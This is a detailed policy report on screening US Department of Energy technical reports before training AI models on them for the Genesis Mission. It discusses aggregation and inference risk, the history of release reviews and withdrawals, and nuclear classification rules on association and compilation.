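# Screening Government Scientific Reports Before Training AI Models on Them

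## The reports, the models and the two risks

Government technical reports record government-funded work by scientists and engineers, such as a pump test, a groundwater survey, an instrument design or a failed experiment. Most never appear in a journal. Librarians call such material grey literature because agencies, laboratories and universities issue it, and commercial publishers seldom do.

Since 2025 the US Department of Energy (DOE), which oversees 17 national laboratories and the country's nuclear weapons work, has been preparing its scientific records as training material for AI models. It intends to let anyone download some of those models. Screening means deciding which records may be used for training and in what form. This is hard because officials wrote most of the rules on releasing reports for single documents, while a model learns from many thousands at once.

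### OSTI's collection

DOE's reports go to its Office of Scientific and Technical Information (OSTI). The office dates from 1947 and, by its own account, grew out of an effort to make research from the Manhattan Project, the wartime program that built the first atomic bombs, as freely available as possible. It collects classified and unclassified results and publishes unclassified ones on OSTI.GOV. The Energy Policy Act of 2005, which OSTI quotes as its mandate, requires the Secretary of Energy to maintain "publicly available collections" of the department's research results.

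OSTI's *STI Product Fact Sheets* give the size of the collection as over 3 million records, and a library guide, Michigan State University Libraries' *OSTI.gov*, gives it as over 4 million. But these records are catalog entries, and many have no report attached. Some 1.7 million are citations to journal articles, a million of which link to publishers' websites. When OSTI.GOV launched in 2018, OSTI counted more than 445,000 full-text documents among nearly 3 million records, or about 15%. The number is presumably higher now, but anyone building a training set from OSTI's full texts should still expect hundreds of thousands of documents, not millions. That is far more than a team of people could read. In 2004 OSTI had only about 60,000 searchable reports online, and those already ran to millions of pages.

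The records cover more than 75 years and most of the physical sciences, along with biology, computing and engineering. Most of the full texts date from 1991 onward. About a quarter are older, according to Open Net Zero's *DOE MARC Records*, a repost of a DOE catalog entry, and some come from DOE's predecessors, including the Atomic Energy Commission.

DOE has deliberately made the collection easy to access in bulk. OSTI's *OAI-PMH for DOE Research and Development Reports* describes a server that lets programs automatically harvest the catalog data for full-text reports. OSTI also offers application programming interfaces, which let software query the site directly. The Department of Energy's *Artificial Intelligence Compliance Plan* (2025) gives their purpose as "to support AI and large-scale analysis use cases." OSTI also works with Google and others to make its records easy for search engines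 to find. Outside developers can therefore already gather much of the public collection, and some probably have. DOE's screening controls only what goes into DOE's own models.

The same plan contains two safeguards. OSTI, with the program offices and the department's lawyers, is responsible for preventing accidental disclosures in released data. The General Counsel's office advises when a model needs training data that carries protective markings. Because markings apply to individual documents, a hundred thousand unmarked public reports would not trigger the second safeguard, whatever they revealed in combination.

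### The Genesis Mission

On November 24, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14363, which launched the Genesis Mission, a DOE-led program to speed up scientific research with AI. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), sets out a plan to train scientific models on federal datasets, "the world's largest collection of such datasets." It directs the Secretary of Energy to build the American Science and Security Platform, a shared system of supercomputers, models and data. The Secretary had 120 days, until late March 2026, to identify a first set of data and model assets and plan how to digitize them and track where each came from.

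Three parts of the order are relevant to screening. The Platform must offer "secure access to appropriate datasets," including proprietary, federally curated and open datasets and those generated on DOE's computers, and that access must respect applicable classification, privacy and intellectual-property protections. The Platform as a whole must meet security requirements, including those for classification. For outside partners, the Secretary must set "uniform and stringent" processes covering datasets, models and computing environments, including compliance with classification, privacy and export-control rules. Export controls restrict the transfer of sensitive goods and technical information to foreign countries and foreign nationals. The Secretary must also set procedures for vetting users and collaborators who want access.

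All of this applies the existing rules unchanged. The order adds no test for whether a collection might be more sensitive than its individual items, or for what a model might derive from it. Its controls on partners govern who may log in and under what agreement. They suit a model that stays on DOE's machines, but the order does not mention publishing a model's weights, which would let people use the model without logging in.

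DOE has since built tools for turning records into training data. The Department of Energy's *What is ModCon?* (2026) describes a consortium that serves the Mission's model-building teams, and its first listed product is a set of pipelines that "transform raw scientific data into training-ready datasets." The American Nuclear Society's *DOE publishes 26 Genesis Mission AI challenges for energy and national security* reports that DOE also wants to convert old nuclear records that exist only on paper or film into searchable datasets, with automatic cross-references to the outcomes of historic tests. DOE wants to keep these datasets in a secure archive with access controls throughout. The access controls are sensible because the cross-references, which are much of the project's purpose, also make the collection more revealing than a stack of papers.

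By its first anniversary the Mission had grown to 297 research projects at 369 institutions, according to the Department of Energy's *FACT SHEET* (2026).

### How a report gets into a model

A language model is a program whose behavior depends on a very large set of numbers called parameters, or weights. Developers set the weights in stages. In pretraining, the model processes an enormous body of text, repeatedly predicting the next word or word fragment. A training program compares each prediction with the actual text and adjusts the weights slightly to make the correct word more likely. Over trillions of fragments, the model learns grammar, facts and a good deal of working knowledge, but it does not store a neat copy of each document. It tends to retain facts that recur in many places and often loses details that appear only once.

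Reinforcement learning (RL) comes later. The model produces several attempts at a problem, a program or another model scores each one, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. This requires problems with answers that a machine can check. Technical reports do not include exercises, so developers can have a model read a document and write a synthetic question with a checkable answer.

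Suppose one report finds that a certain paint loses 0.03 millimeters a year in sea air, and a second report, by other people, notes that a footbridge in a coastal town has a coat of that paint 0.30 millimeters thick. Given both reports, a question-writing model might generate the question of how long the coat will take to lose half its thickness. The answer is five years (0.15 divided by 0.03), a figure that neither report contains. Pretraining on the reports would reward the model being trained for predicting the sentences they do contain. RL on the question would reward it for reaching the correct answer, and RL on thousands of such questions would reward the general habit of finding two facts and combining them. How far that habit carries over to new material would need to be tested by experiment.

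After training a model, the developer can keep the weights on its own servers and sell access to the model, or it can publish the weights. Axios' *Reflection AI to power Genesis Mission* (2026) defines open-weight models as those "where the trained parameters are available to the public." Anyone with enough computing power can run such a model privately and train it further, including to remove its refusals to help with dangerous requests. The developer cannot monitor how people use the copies or recall them.

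Uplift is the standard way of asking whether a model makes harm more likely. It means how much more a person can do toward a harmful end with the model than with the other sources they have. In an experiment one could write it as a difference:

uplift = (success rate with the model) − (success rate with other sources only)

The second term matters a great deal because, if the training reports are public, a person without the model already has the reports, a search engine and other available models. A model that only repeats a report may therefore add almost nothing, but one that saves someone two years of reading could add a lot even if it contains no secrets.

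### Genesis-Science-1

DOE and Arcee AI, a San Francisco company that builds open-weight models, announced the Mission's first open-weight model on July 22, 2026. *Genesis-Science-1* (Arcee AI, 2026) describes a "trillion-parameter-class language model" joined to a control system for long scientific jobs. Arcee's biggest model until then, Trinity Large, has 400 billion parameters and uses 13 billion of them for any one word fragment. *Arcee AI raises Series B at a $1bn+ valuation* (Dina, 2026) reports that the company puts the cost of its entire 2025 lineup, including Trinity Large, at about $20 million.

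*Announcing Genesis-Science-1, an Open-Weight Model for Scientific Research* (Arcee AI, 2026) describes how Arcee and DOE divide the work. Arcee secures the computing, curates the data, trains the model and handles evaluation and release. DOE's scientists supply reviewed material, define representative tasks, design evaluations and validate the results. The laboratories may contribute experimental data, simulation outputs, run logs from supercomputers, collections on materials and chemistry, and research software. Much of the training will take place in "workbenches," which are replicas of a working research setup with old code, half-finished runs and conflicting logs. The model has to complete a job there and reach a sound result.

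The Department of Energy (2026) also invites universities, companies, nonprofits and laboratories to contribute material through an online portal, which has two tracks. The pretraining track, which also covers related stages, takes scientific text, code, documentation and structured technical collections. The post-training track covers the stages after pretraining and takes worked examples, "reinforcement-learning tasks," scoring rubrics and verifiers, which are programs that check an answer. In the first round, applications for the pretraining track closed on August 14, and selected contributors had to deliver their material by August 28. The delivery date for the post-training track was September 14. Applicants at first send only descriptions, which go through five selection gates, including one on rights and handling. The Department of Energy (2026) announced the wider Genesis Open Models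 Initiative on August 7 and said to expect further deadlines about every three months.

None of these announcements mentions using OSTI's reports as training data or having a model write questions from reports. Both would fit the calls, since technical reports are scientific text and checkable questions can serve as RL tasks. But the RL that DOE and Arcee describe in any detail mostly involves repairing code and running simulations.

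Arcee promises that "materials will enter the program only after completing the Department's release-review process." This promise directly follows the list of what the national laboratories may contribute, and it is unclear whether it also covers datasets from companies or universities. The promise applies to materials, and neither DOE nor Arcee describes a similar review of the assembled collection or a security review of the finished weights, although Arcee's duties include evaluation.

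The control system around the model runs tools in sealed-off environments, logs each step and has people approve decisions on safety, security and publication. Downloading the weights does not provide these protections. The Department of Energy's *About Genesis-Science-1* acknowledges that open weights still need permissions, evaluations and audit logs, and that "the institution responsible for the work" has to enforce them. A national laboratory is such an institution, but a member of the public who downloads the weights may not be accountable to anyone. The same page says a laboratory may need to run the model on its own machines, keep one version for years and adapt it to a narrow field. These are good reasons for laboratories to hold the weights, but weaker reasons for publishing them to everyone. DOE justifies public release instead by arguing that it lowers barriers to advanced AI and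 serves open science.

As of December 5, 2026, Genesis-Science-1 does not appear to be out. Arcee had promised the weights, a technical report and public demonstrations "later this year." In August, FedScoop reported that the model was under development, and in mid-September Dina still listed Trinity Large as the largest of Arcee's Trinity models. DOE's anniversary fact sheet of November 24 opens with a list of the first year's milestones, which includes the research projects and a new supercomputer but no released model. If the weights are unpublished, DOE can still change what goes into them. DOE also has another partner of this kind. In May, Axios reported that Reflection AI, another open-weight developer, would provide models at the national laboratories.

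### Aggregation and inference

People who worry about training AI models on public reports often treat two separate concerns as one. Database security specialists distinguished them in the 1980s and 1990s while designing systems for military and intelligence users. Those systems held records at several levels of classification and served people with different clearances. The designers found that checking each record against each user's clearance fell short in two distinct ways.

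Aggregation risk is the risk that a collection is more sensitive than any item in it. For example, a bakery might give each customer a card with the recipe for the loaf they just bought. A single card matters little, but someone who collected all four hundred would have the bakery's whole cookbook and could open a rival shop. They would not need to deduce anything that wasn't on the cards.

Inference risk is the risk that a reader or a model can work out a sensitive fact that is not written in any item. Suppose an office calendar shows the meeting room reserved for Friday at four, with no reason given. The kitchen has an order for a cake with forty candles, and the staff page shows that one person, Ana, turns forty that day. Nobody has written down that Ana will have a surprise party, but anyone who sees all three items can work it out. A colleague who already knew Ana's age would need only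 two of them.

Aggregation and inference need different remedies. A database owner can counter aggregation by limiting how much any one user takes out, or by protecting the whole set at a higher level than its parts. Limits on quantity do little against inference, because a deduction may need very few facts and the reader may already know some of them. The owner has to think of the deduction before someone else does and hide one of the facts it depends on. The two problems also overlap in practice, since a fuller collection makes more deductions possible. US nuclear classification uses its own related terms, association and compilation, whose legal definitions do not exactly match those of the database terms.

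In AI, aggregation risk is clearest in the training set, which somebody has to assemble, clean and store, and which a partner company may hold. The model's weights are a copy of that set with many details missing. Inference risk is greater in the trained model than in the training set, because the model can draw conclusions from the reports itself, even for a user who would not have known which ones to open.

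### The four objects and the central question

A reviewer could examine four things between a public report and a published model, and a rule that covers one may not cover the next. The table shows all four for the footbridge.

| Object | In the footbridge example | Who can withdraw it |
|---|---|---|
| The single report | One gives the rate of paint loss; the other gives the thickness of the coat | DOE can take down its own copy, though other copies may survive |
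| The collection | Both reports, cleaned and stored together | Whoever assembled it, as long as it has not spread |
| The question set | The question and its answer, "five years" | Whoever wrote it, as long as it has not spread |
| The weights | Some ability to work out answers of that kind | Nobody, after open release |

The question set is the easiest of the four to overlook because it looks like a by-product of documents that have already passed review. But its answer key may state conclusions that no reviewer saw because they were in no document. The question set is also the last object in the chain that a reviewer can read and object to, since nobody can yet reliably extract a list of conclusions from a model's trillion weights.

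The central question is whether turning public reports into questions, and training a model on them by reinforcement learning, creates a risk that rules written for single documents do not catch. There is a reasonable argument that it creates little or no such risk. The reports are public, their authors and reviewers knew that experts would read them side by side, and a capable model that never trained on them can fetch them through OSTI's interfaces and reason over them. If this is right, the training only makes an existing ability more convenient, and the money would be better spent on checking for reports that should never have been public. The opposing argument is that single-document review misses two steps. The first is writing answers that were in no report. The second is giving the model practice in combining facts, which makes the resulting skill available to anyone who downloads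 the weights.

Which case is stronger depends largely on how much the practice improves a model on material outside its training questions, and how much extra help the improved model gives someone who already has the reports and a good general model. Both can be measured. It also depends on how carefully anyone originally reviewed the reports.

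## Tracing what review each report has already had

A reviewer screening a few hundred thousand public reports should first find out where each one came from and who checked it before release. A laboratory report from last spring, a university's final report on a grant and a scanned typescript from 1958 can look much alike in OSTI's catalog, but different people checked them under different rules, and some may never have been checked.

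### From the author to OSTI

The Department of Energy's current rule is Order 241.1D, *Scientific and Technical Information Management* (2026), which replaced a 2024 order on August 5, 2026. Contractors run nearly all the national laboratories, and the version of the order in a laboratory's contract stays in force until the parties amend it, so two laboratories may be following different versions today. A reviewer checking a report from 1995 would need to know the rules of 1995.

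At a national laboratory, the author submits the finished report to the laboratory's release process. Specialists check it and add any markings that limit access. One or more Releasing Officials then confirm that what goes to OSTI complies with the order. The order leaves most of the procedure to each site. UCOR, a DOE cleanup contractor in Tennessee, requires its Classification Officer or a designee to approve anything, old or new, in a "classified subject area" before public release. Under a rule like this, whether a report needs approval depends largely on who decides its subject area.

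OSTI receives both public and restricted reports. Its *STI Product Type Factsheet for DOE Laboratory Researchers* explains that public reports go on OSTI.GOV in full, while DOE staff can apply for access to restricted ones through a separate search tool. Classified reports follow another route, as does unclassified controlled nuclear information (UCNI), which covers nuclear facilities, materials and weapons and is protected by the Atomic Energy Act. For other reports, OSTI relies on the access limit that the laboratory supplies, so a wrong entry could put a restricted report on the public site.

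Universities and companies with DOE grants upload their reports to DOE's E-Link system. According to OSTI's *STI Product Type Factsheet for Financial Assistance Awardees/Grantees*, the office that made the award, the program office that paid for it, or both review the report there before it becomes public. OSTI can also collect papers and data automatically from publishers and other repositories, and these may have had only the review that the original host required. The order does not list a second review of the contents among the duties of OSTI's director.

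### What the checks cover

The 2026 order names the kinds of information that DOE must protect but does not set out a step-by-step review. Its 2010 predecessor required a classification review of anything potentially classified (Department of Energy, 2010). In practice, a laboratory has to settle the following points before it releases a report.

| Check | What the reviewer decides about the report | What happens if the answer is yes |
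|---|---|---|
| Classification | Does it contain classified information, such as Restricted Data on nuclear weapons? | It stays on classified systems |
| UCNI | Does it contain protected but unclassified nuclear information? | OSTI handles it separately |
| Export control | Does it contain technical information that the law restricts foreign nationals from receiving? | The laboratory marks it and limits access |
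| Controlled unclassified information (CUI) | Does a law, regulation or government-wide policy require or permit protection? | The laboratory marks it, and readers need approval |
| Patents and partners' data | Does it reveal an unpatented invention or a company's protected data? | The laboratory delays or restricts it |
| Science and Technology Risk Matrix | Is the research on a topic that DOE lists as restricted? | The laboratory notifies the responsible DOE offices before publication |

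A reviewer makes each of these decisions about one document. The paint and footbridge reports from earlier would pass all six checks, and neither reviewer would have reason to know about the other report. Classification rules provide for compilations, but a laboratory releasing one report has no particular collection to apply them to. The Risk Matrix comes closest to looking beyond a single document because it deals with topics, but a single completed piece of research triggers it, and the order requires the laboratory only to notify the DOE offices, not to wait for their approval.

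A program office may ask for a protected final report and a public version, and OSTI collects both. A reviewer who finds the public version should check whether a fuller one exists. If it does, someone has already judged that part of the work needed protection, and a model might reconstruct that part.

After releasing a report, contractors must still tell OSTI, to the best of their knowledge, when they change its access limits, correct its contents or permanently remove it from a website. Under its 2011 version of these rules, Berkeley Lab had its cybersecurity staff review every known case of accidental publication. But the order does not require anyone to notify people who have already downloaded a copy, so someone who built a training set in June would have to check OSTI again to learn of a withdrawal in July.

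### What DOE tells Genesis teams

The Department of Energy's *Prepare for Data Preservation and Sharing* gives similar advice to Genesis Mission research teams about the data they produce. Teams should have all "digital objects" reviewed before sharing them outside the originating collaboration. They should consult their institution's research, publications or technology-transfer office about release rules, inventions, export control and security.

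The term "digital objects" would cover a set of synthetic questions or a model's weights, neither of which the 2026 order names in its list of product types. A question set from a DOE-funded project might count as "scientific data" under the order, but weights are harder to place. However, the advice refers teams to the same offices that review single reports, and it does not address what a dataset might reveal alongside other datasets. It also applies only to sharing outside the collaboration, so a company in the collaboration could receive material before this review unless another rule prevented it.

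The same guidance encourages teams to share as much as they can, partly because this adds to the data available for training AI. That is a reasonable goal for a science agency, but it gives teams a reason to want a quick review. The Department of Energy also wants teams to record where data came from and how it has changed, from the start of a project, and offers templates for "data cards" that describe each dataset in a standard form. This could work well for new data, but someone will have to reconstruct the history of reports that are decades old, and three earlier episodes suggest how much that history can vary.

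### The Kyl-Lott reviews

In 1995 President Clinton ordered agencies to declassify most historically valuable records automatically once they were 25 years old. Over the next decade agencies declassified more than a billion pages. According to the History News Network, DOE's security officials became concerned that files from the State Department and other agencies contained nuclear information that nobody had marked. Congress responded with the Kyl-Lott Amendment, which Clinton signed on October 17, 1998.

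The amendment concerns Restricted Data and Formerly Restricted Data. Formerly Restricted Data is still classified, despite its name, and mostly relates to the military use of nuclear weapons. An agency may not declassify a record until someone has read it page by page for either kind of information, unless the record is "highly unlikely" to contain any. The requirement is still law, though Congress moved it to a different part of the US Code in 2025. PolicyRisk's *Protection Against Inadvertent Release of Restricted Data and Formerly Restricted Data* reproduces the current text.

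DOE also went back through files already open at the National Archives, but it did not read most of them page by page. Krusten's *Results of DoE reviews at NARA*, a former archivist's summary of a May 2001 *Washington Post* article, cites DOE figures showing that reviewers had sampled about 200 million pages, looked more closely at about 107 million and set aside about 30 million for page-by-page review.

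DOE sent Congress a numbered series of reports on what it found. The series includes a letter about an early audit (Department of Energy, 2000) and the much fuller *Twenty-Fifth Report on Inadvertent Releases of Restricted Data and Formerly Restricted Data* (Department of Energy, 2007). *Lost and Found* (Secrecy News, 2004) and *DOE Reports on Inadvertent Disclosures of Classified Info* (Aftergood, 2006) give the counts from two other reports in the series.

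| Report to Congress | Pages examined | Pages with classified nuclear information | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second, February 2000 | about 52 million | 40 | Department of Energy; Krusten |
| Third | about 100 million | 840 | Department of Energy |
| Twelfth, August 2003 | 1.2 million | 574 | Secrecy News |
| Twenty-first | 2,591,400 | 9 | Department of Energy |
| Twenty-second, August 2006 | over 465,000 | 736 | Aftergood |
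| Twenty-fifth, May 2007 | 4,031,160 | 1,193 | Department of Energy |

The yield ranges from less than one page in a million to more than one in a thousand. Some of this variation presumably reflects how closely reviewers read, since the early totals probably include many pages that they only sampled. Much of the rest must come from differences between the files. One agency's files from one decade can have a far higher yield than another's, so an average for a whole collection would be a poor guide to any part of it.

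By August 2006, DOE had covered 204 million pages at a cost of nearly $22 million and found 2,766 documents, or almost $8,000 per document, according to figures Aftergood quotes from William Burr of the National Security Archive, a private research group. Readers also lost access to a good deal of harmless material along with the classified pages. The nine pages in the twenty-first report were on seven reels of microfilm and one glass slide, and the Archives withdrew every reel whole. Each reel held the equivalent of about 2,100 pages, so readers lost access to nearly 15,000 pages.

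DOE's counts also suggest how the mistakes happened. Of the 515 documents in the twenty-fifth report, 307 had the wrong markings, as did all nine in the twenty-first. A reviewer who relied on markings would have missed these documents. Training made a large difference. In one quarter, DOE checked more than 1.66 million newly declassified pages and found three documents that agencies had wrongly declassified, while a search of about 1.36 million pages for the same report had found 315.

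These figures do not give an error rate for OSTI's collection. The twenty-first and twenty-fifth reports both note that none of the documents came from DOE or its predecessors. They came from bodies such as the Army, the Navy and the State Department, whose reviewers knew less about nuclear secrets. The documents were also government files, many of them once classified, whereas laboratories wrote most of OSTI's public reports for release. OSTI's collection probably has fewer errors of this kind, although old reports that DOE's predecessors declassified deserve more suspicion than new ones.

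Withdrawn records could stay closed to the public for a long time. While searching for nuclear information, DOE's reviewers also flagged records that seemed to need protection for other reasons. The Information Security Oversight Office's *Audit of the Withdrawal of Records from Public Access* (2006) estimated that 2,164 of these were still waiting for the Archives to review them or refer them to another agency. The Archives could not keep up with DOE's reviewers. A record with nuclear information can be reopened only if the Secretary of Energy and the head of the agency holding it agree to declassify it.

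The same audit covered ten efforts by several agencies to re-screen open files, which together removed at least 25,315 records. The auditors examined 1,353 of these and concluded that 64% clearly deserved to stay classified, 24% clearly did not and 12% were questionable. People who re-screen public documents therefore also withdraw many that should have stayed public. In one case the CIA withdrew many unclassified records to disguise which ones it was trying to protect. The audit left out DOE's nuclear withdrawals, which come under a different law, so it does not show how often DOE was right.

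### Los Alamos after September 2001

In 1997 Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designed the first atomic bombs, began putting thousands of its unclassified reports online. It withdrew them after the attacks of September 11, 2001, apparently at the request of the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of DOE that runs the weapons program. The evidence for this request is thin. In an engineering forum thread, *Restrict Access to LANL Reports due to 911?* (2001), an anonymous user posted a reply from the laboratory's library, which attributed the change to NNSA and said it could release no reports to the public until NNSA gave further clarification.

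The public record has no count of pages examined or sensitive items found, and the laboratory may have withdrawn the reports without first reading them. *Los Alamos Technical Reports and Publications*, an index by the Federation of American Scientists, describes the withdrawn material as thousands of reports on nuclear science and technology, along with historical and policy publications. That breadth suggests the laboratory closed the collection as a whole.

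No one published a figure for how much the removals hurt research, either. Steven Aftergood, who ran the federation's project on government secrecy, told the Associated Press (2002) that researchers now either spent extra time tracking down a missing document or produced worse work without it. Other agencies had also pulled material from their websites, and the watchdog group OMB Watch was filing Freedom of Information Act requests just to learn what they had removed.

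Two independent researchers, Gregory Walker and Carey Sublette, had saved most of the withdrawn collection, nearly ten gigabytes of it, and by February 2004 the federation was posting indexes and offering copies. By 2013 the Los Alamos National Laboratory library again listed PDF links for most of the laboratory's reports from 1943 to 2006.

This makes a past withdrawal hard to interpret. A report that was offline in 2003 may have contained something sensitive, or it may just have been in the same online library as something that worried an official. A withdrawal gives a reviewer reason to look for an explanation, but it is weak evidence of danger on its own.

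### NASA's closure of its reports server

NASA's case involved export control. The agency runs the NASA Technical Reports Server, a public database of aerospace reports much like OSTI's. In March 2013 it abruptly took the whole server offline, as Secrecy News reported in *NASA Technical Reports Database Goes Dark* (2013). Members of Congress, chiefly Representative Frank Wolf, had raised concerns that it contained export-controlled information.

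NASA began by checking release paperwork rather than searching reports for controlled information. According to an internal notice that beSpacific published, staff were checking every document marked "publicly available" for an approved release form with an export-control signature. This kind of check is quick and can cover a whole collection, but a missing form does not make a report sensitive, and a signature does not guarantee that the signer read the report carefully.

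The server came back in part after about seven weeks. Aftergood (2013) reported in *NASA Technical Report Database Partly Back Online* on May 9 that NASA had restored journal publications, magazine articles and other items already in the public domain. Hundreds of thousands of documents were still waiting for a formal export-control review, and it is unclear how many of them contained controlled information. Aftergood argued that NASA should have searched for controlled information and removed only that. This is a fair criticism, although NASA would have needed to know which documents to suspect to do a focused search.

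*Export Controls* (2014), by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, drew together several earlier checks that gave good reason to doubt the paperwork. NASA's own audits in 2011 found that about 20% of sampled documents from seven of its centers had not followed the release process. At one center, a 2013 review found that about 10% of scientific and technical publications had gone out without an export-control review. The reasons were a lack of resources and "deliberate action by authors" to avoid the review. NASA's Inspector General had found the same problem at four centers for 2005 and 2006, at a rate of over 8%.

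The workload explains some of this. In 2013 two officials at one center, neither working full time on export control, had to review more than 2,000 publications and more than 3,000 visits by foreign nationals. Some export-control officials also told GAO that they had reversed decisions under pressure from managers, so a signed form could differ from the signer's original decision.

GAO did not check whether the unreviewed documents contained controlled information, so its percentages measure missing reviews, and the share of harmful releases may be far smaller. The percentages also describe NASA over a decade ago. Still, DOE's laboratories also have authors who want to publish and small offices that have to read everything, so it would be optimistic to assume that every report on OSTI.GOV went through every step. Checking a sample of reports against the laboratories' release files would show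 how often steps were missed, at least for recent years, and would cost fairly little.

### What to record for each report

A reviewer needs an entry for every report because a single data card for a hundred thousand reports would hide important differences between them. The table shows what the entry for the invented paint report might contain.

| Field | What to record | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
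| Source | Where this copy came from, its report number and a digital fingerprint of the file | OSTI.GOV, report PX-114 |
| Dates | When the authors finished it, when it became public and when someone downloaded this copy | 1994; 1995; September 3, 2026 |
| Reviewing body | Who approved release and which checks they made | Laboratory release office; classification and patents; export control unknown |
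| Restriction | Any access limit, past or present, and whether a fuller protected version exists | None marked; no fuller version found |
| Later changes | Any correction, withdrawal or restoration, with the reason if known | Offline 2002 to 2009 with the whole site; no reason given |

A digital fingerprint is a short code that a program computes from a file. The code changes if anyone alters the file, so the reviewer can use it to tell whether the copy in the training set is the version that somebody approved.

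"Unknown" will probably be the most common entry under reviewing body, and it should be kept separate from "none." A 1965 report cannot have had a CUI review, because the government created that category only in 2010. A 2015 report should have a release file somewhere, and if the laboratory cannot find it, a person should read the report before it goes into a training set. If the reviewer had to treat both reports alike, they would either waste effort on the first or approve the second without enough scrutiny.

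Developers should also link the entries to the question set by tagging each synthetic question with the reports behind it. If a report is later withdrawn, they can then remove the questions based on it too. Without the tags, the question about the paint could remain in the set after DOE had withdrawn both of its sources. This works only until training, because removing a report's influence from a trained model generally means training it again.

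### Copies held elsewhere

Withdrawing a report does not reliably keep it from the public. Aftergood noted that when NASA closed its server, copies of much of the collection were on foreign websites, and paper copies of some withheld reports were for sale on eBay. The Information Security Oversight Office found that withdrawing a record often did little to reduce the harm, especially if someone had published it elsewhere, and could make matters worse by drawing attention to it.

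Copies therefore reduce the benefit of leaving a report out of DOE's training set. Some benefit remains because finding a copy in an obscure archive is harder than asking a model.

Developers usually pretrain on large amounts of text from the web, so a report that DOE has removed from its own contribution can also come back into the training set through a mirror site. To keep it out, the developer needs a list of what DOE has withdrawn and has to compare those reports with all the training text, including scans with different file names and slightly different wording. An outsider who saw the list would learn exactly which public documents worried the government, so DOE should keep it under access controls even when every report on it is still public somewhere.

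## Judging whether a collection is more sensitive than its parts

A report can pass every release check and still form part of a classified collection. DOE's rule on nuclear secrets, *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (10 CFR Part 1045, 2018), allows officials to classify a combination of facts that are each unclassified. A presidential order does the same for other national security information. Neither mentions AI training, but they are the closest thing in US law to a test for a training set made of public reports.

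### Association and compilation

Part 1045 implements the Atomic Energy Act's provisions on Restricted Data, which covers the design, manufacture and use of nuclear weapons, the production of special nuclear material (mainly plutonium and enriched uranium) and the use of that material to produce energy. Most government secrets begin when an official decides to classify something. With Restricted Data, DOE presumes that new information within the definition is classified, even if no official has seen it, until its Director of the Office of Classification rules on it.

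Unclassified facts can become classified together in two ways. Association applies to two or more facts that "when combined in a specific way result in a classified statement." Compilation applies to a large number of items, often similar ones, whose "selection, arrangement, or completeness" adds enough value to merit classification. A compilation can be classified even if it yields no such statement, because the collection as a whole would help an adversary.

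These legal terms resemble inference risk and aggregation risk but are narrower. Both apply to "matter," which means a document, file or other representation of information, so someone must have already put the facts in one place. If a reader finds one fact in a report and already knows the other, no document contains the combination and a classifier has nothing to mark.

Derivative classifiers, trained staff who apply rulings that DOE has already made, make most of the decisions. They use classification guides that list the topics in a technical field and whether each is classified. They can classify a document by association if the guidance covers the resulting statement. They can classify a compilation only if a guide topic applies to the compilation itself. If none does, the Director decides, although Defense Department officials can also decide for Formerly Restricted Data.

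A classifier who finds no guidance may not improvise and must ask the official who manages Restricted Data at their agency. If that official knows of nothing suitable, the material goes to the Director. The Director has 30 days to check whether existing guidance covers the material and must report any new decision within 90 days of receiving the material. Meanwhile, everyone must protect it at least as Secret, the middle of the three classification levels.

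### An example with facts A, B and C

Suppose one public report contains fact A and another contains fact B. Both facts are unclassified, but combining them in a certain way reveals statement S, which a guide lists as classified. If a contractor writes a summary that combines them this way, a classifier can classify the summary by association. If the summary has separate paragraph markings, the paragraph that gives only A gets the same marking as the one that gives only B, because each supplies part of S. The two original reports stay public, since neither contains the combination. The contractor could probably release a version of the summary without B.

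Fact C is one of 400 entries of the same kind, each given in a different public report. No two of them together lead to anything secret. But if someone gathers all 400 into a sorted table, a classifier can classify the table by compilation, provided a guide has a topic on tables of that sort. Deleting C would not help, because 399 entries are nearly as useful as 400. For the same reason, Part 1045 forbids paragraph-by-paragraph markings on anything classified by compilation.

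Suppose a developer's dataset contains fact A and the whole table. A classifier suspects that the two together are sensitive, but no guide mentions the combination. The classifier has to refer it, and the developer has to treat the dataset as Secret for up to three months. DOE's first pretraining contributors had two weeks to deliver their material, so one referral could have taken longer than that.

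### What counts against classification

The Director may not classify information to hide a mistake, to spare someone embarrassment or to withhold facts that concern only public health or the environment. If none of these applies, the Director considers which subjects DOE generally presumes to be classified or unclassified, and then weighs seven criteria.

The first criterion is whether the information is "so widely known or readily apparent to knowledgeable observers" that classifying it would damage the classification system's credibility. The next four concern whether publication would expose US weapons to countermeasures, help another country or a terrorist group, or damage foreign relations. The last two are the benefits of publication to the public and to government programs. If significant doubt remains about the need to classify the information, the Director cannot classify it.

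Capable AI models could change how the first criterion works. If several public models already give S to anyone who asks, S is readily apparent in a fairly literal sense, and classifying it would achieve little. But only people who already know S can show that the models get it right. The availability of S from existing models would also be a poor reason to release a new model that is better at finding statements like S, because each release would help justify the next.

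The subjects that DOE generally presumes to be unclassified include basic science, most of civilian nuclear power, magnetic fusion and the general effects of nuclear weapons, but not uranium enrichment technology. Much of OSTI's collection is basic science or engineering, so a reviewer can start by assuming that most of it is harmless. However, the presumption is only a starting point, and it applies to the subject of the information. Facts A and B could both come from ordinary chemistry while S belonged to weapons design. A reviewer who sorted reports by subject would classify the reports containing A and B as safe.

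A subject's earlier declassification also gives only limited reassurance. The Director can decide that new information in a declassified subject is Restricted Data, unless it has spread widely in the open literature. That exception may cover A and B but not S, if S has never appeared in print.

### The executive order and the mosaic effect

The White House's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) covers national security information outside the Atomic Energy Act, such as military plans and weaknesses in infrastructure. It is still in force. In August 2026, the director of the Information Security Oversight Office, which oversees classification across the government, wrote in the office's *Reforming the "Court of Last Resort" for Declassification Decisions* that this order defines the rules for national security classification.

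Part 1045 is also in force. The Department of Energy's *Zero-Based Regulating* (2026) would have ended it in July 2031 unless the Secretary renewed it. The department withdrew that plan on July 9 after critical comments, but an identical proposal was still pending, according to Foley & Lardner's *DOE Withdraws Direct Final Rule on Zero-Based Regulating* (2026).

The order also uses the word "compilation," but in a sense closer to what Part 1045 calls association. Officials may classify a compilation of unclassified items if it reveals "an additional association or relationship" that the items do not reveal separately and that meets the usual standards for classification. They must also be able to identify or describe the damage that disclosure would cause. The table of four hundred entries might not qualify for classification under the order, because it is complete but reveals no new relationship.

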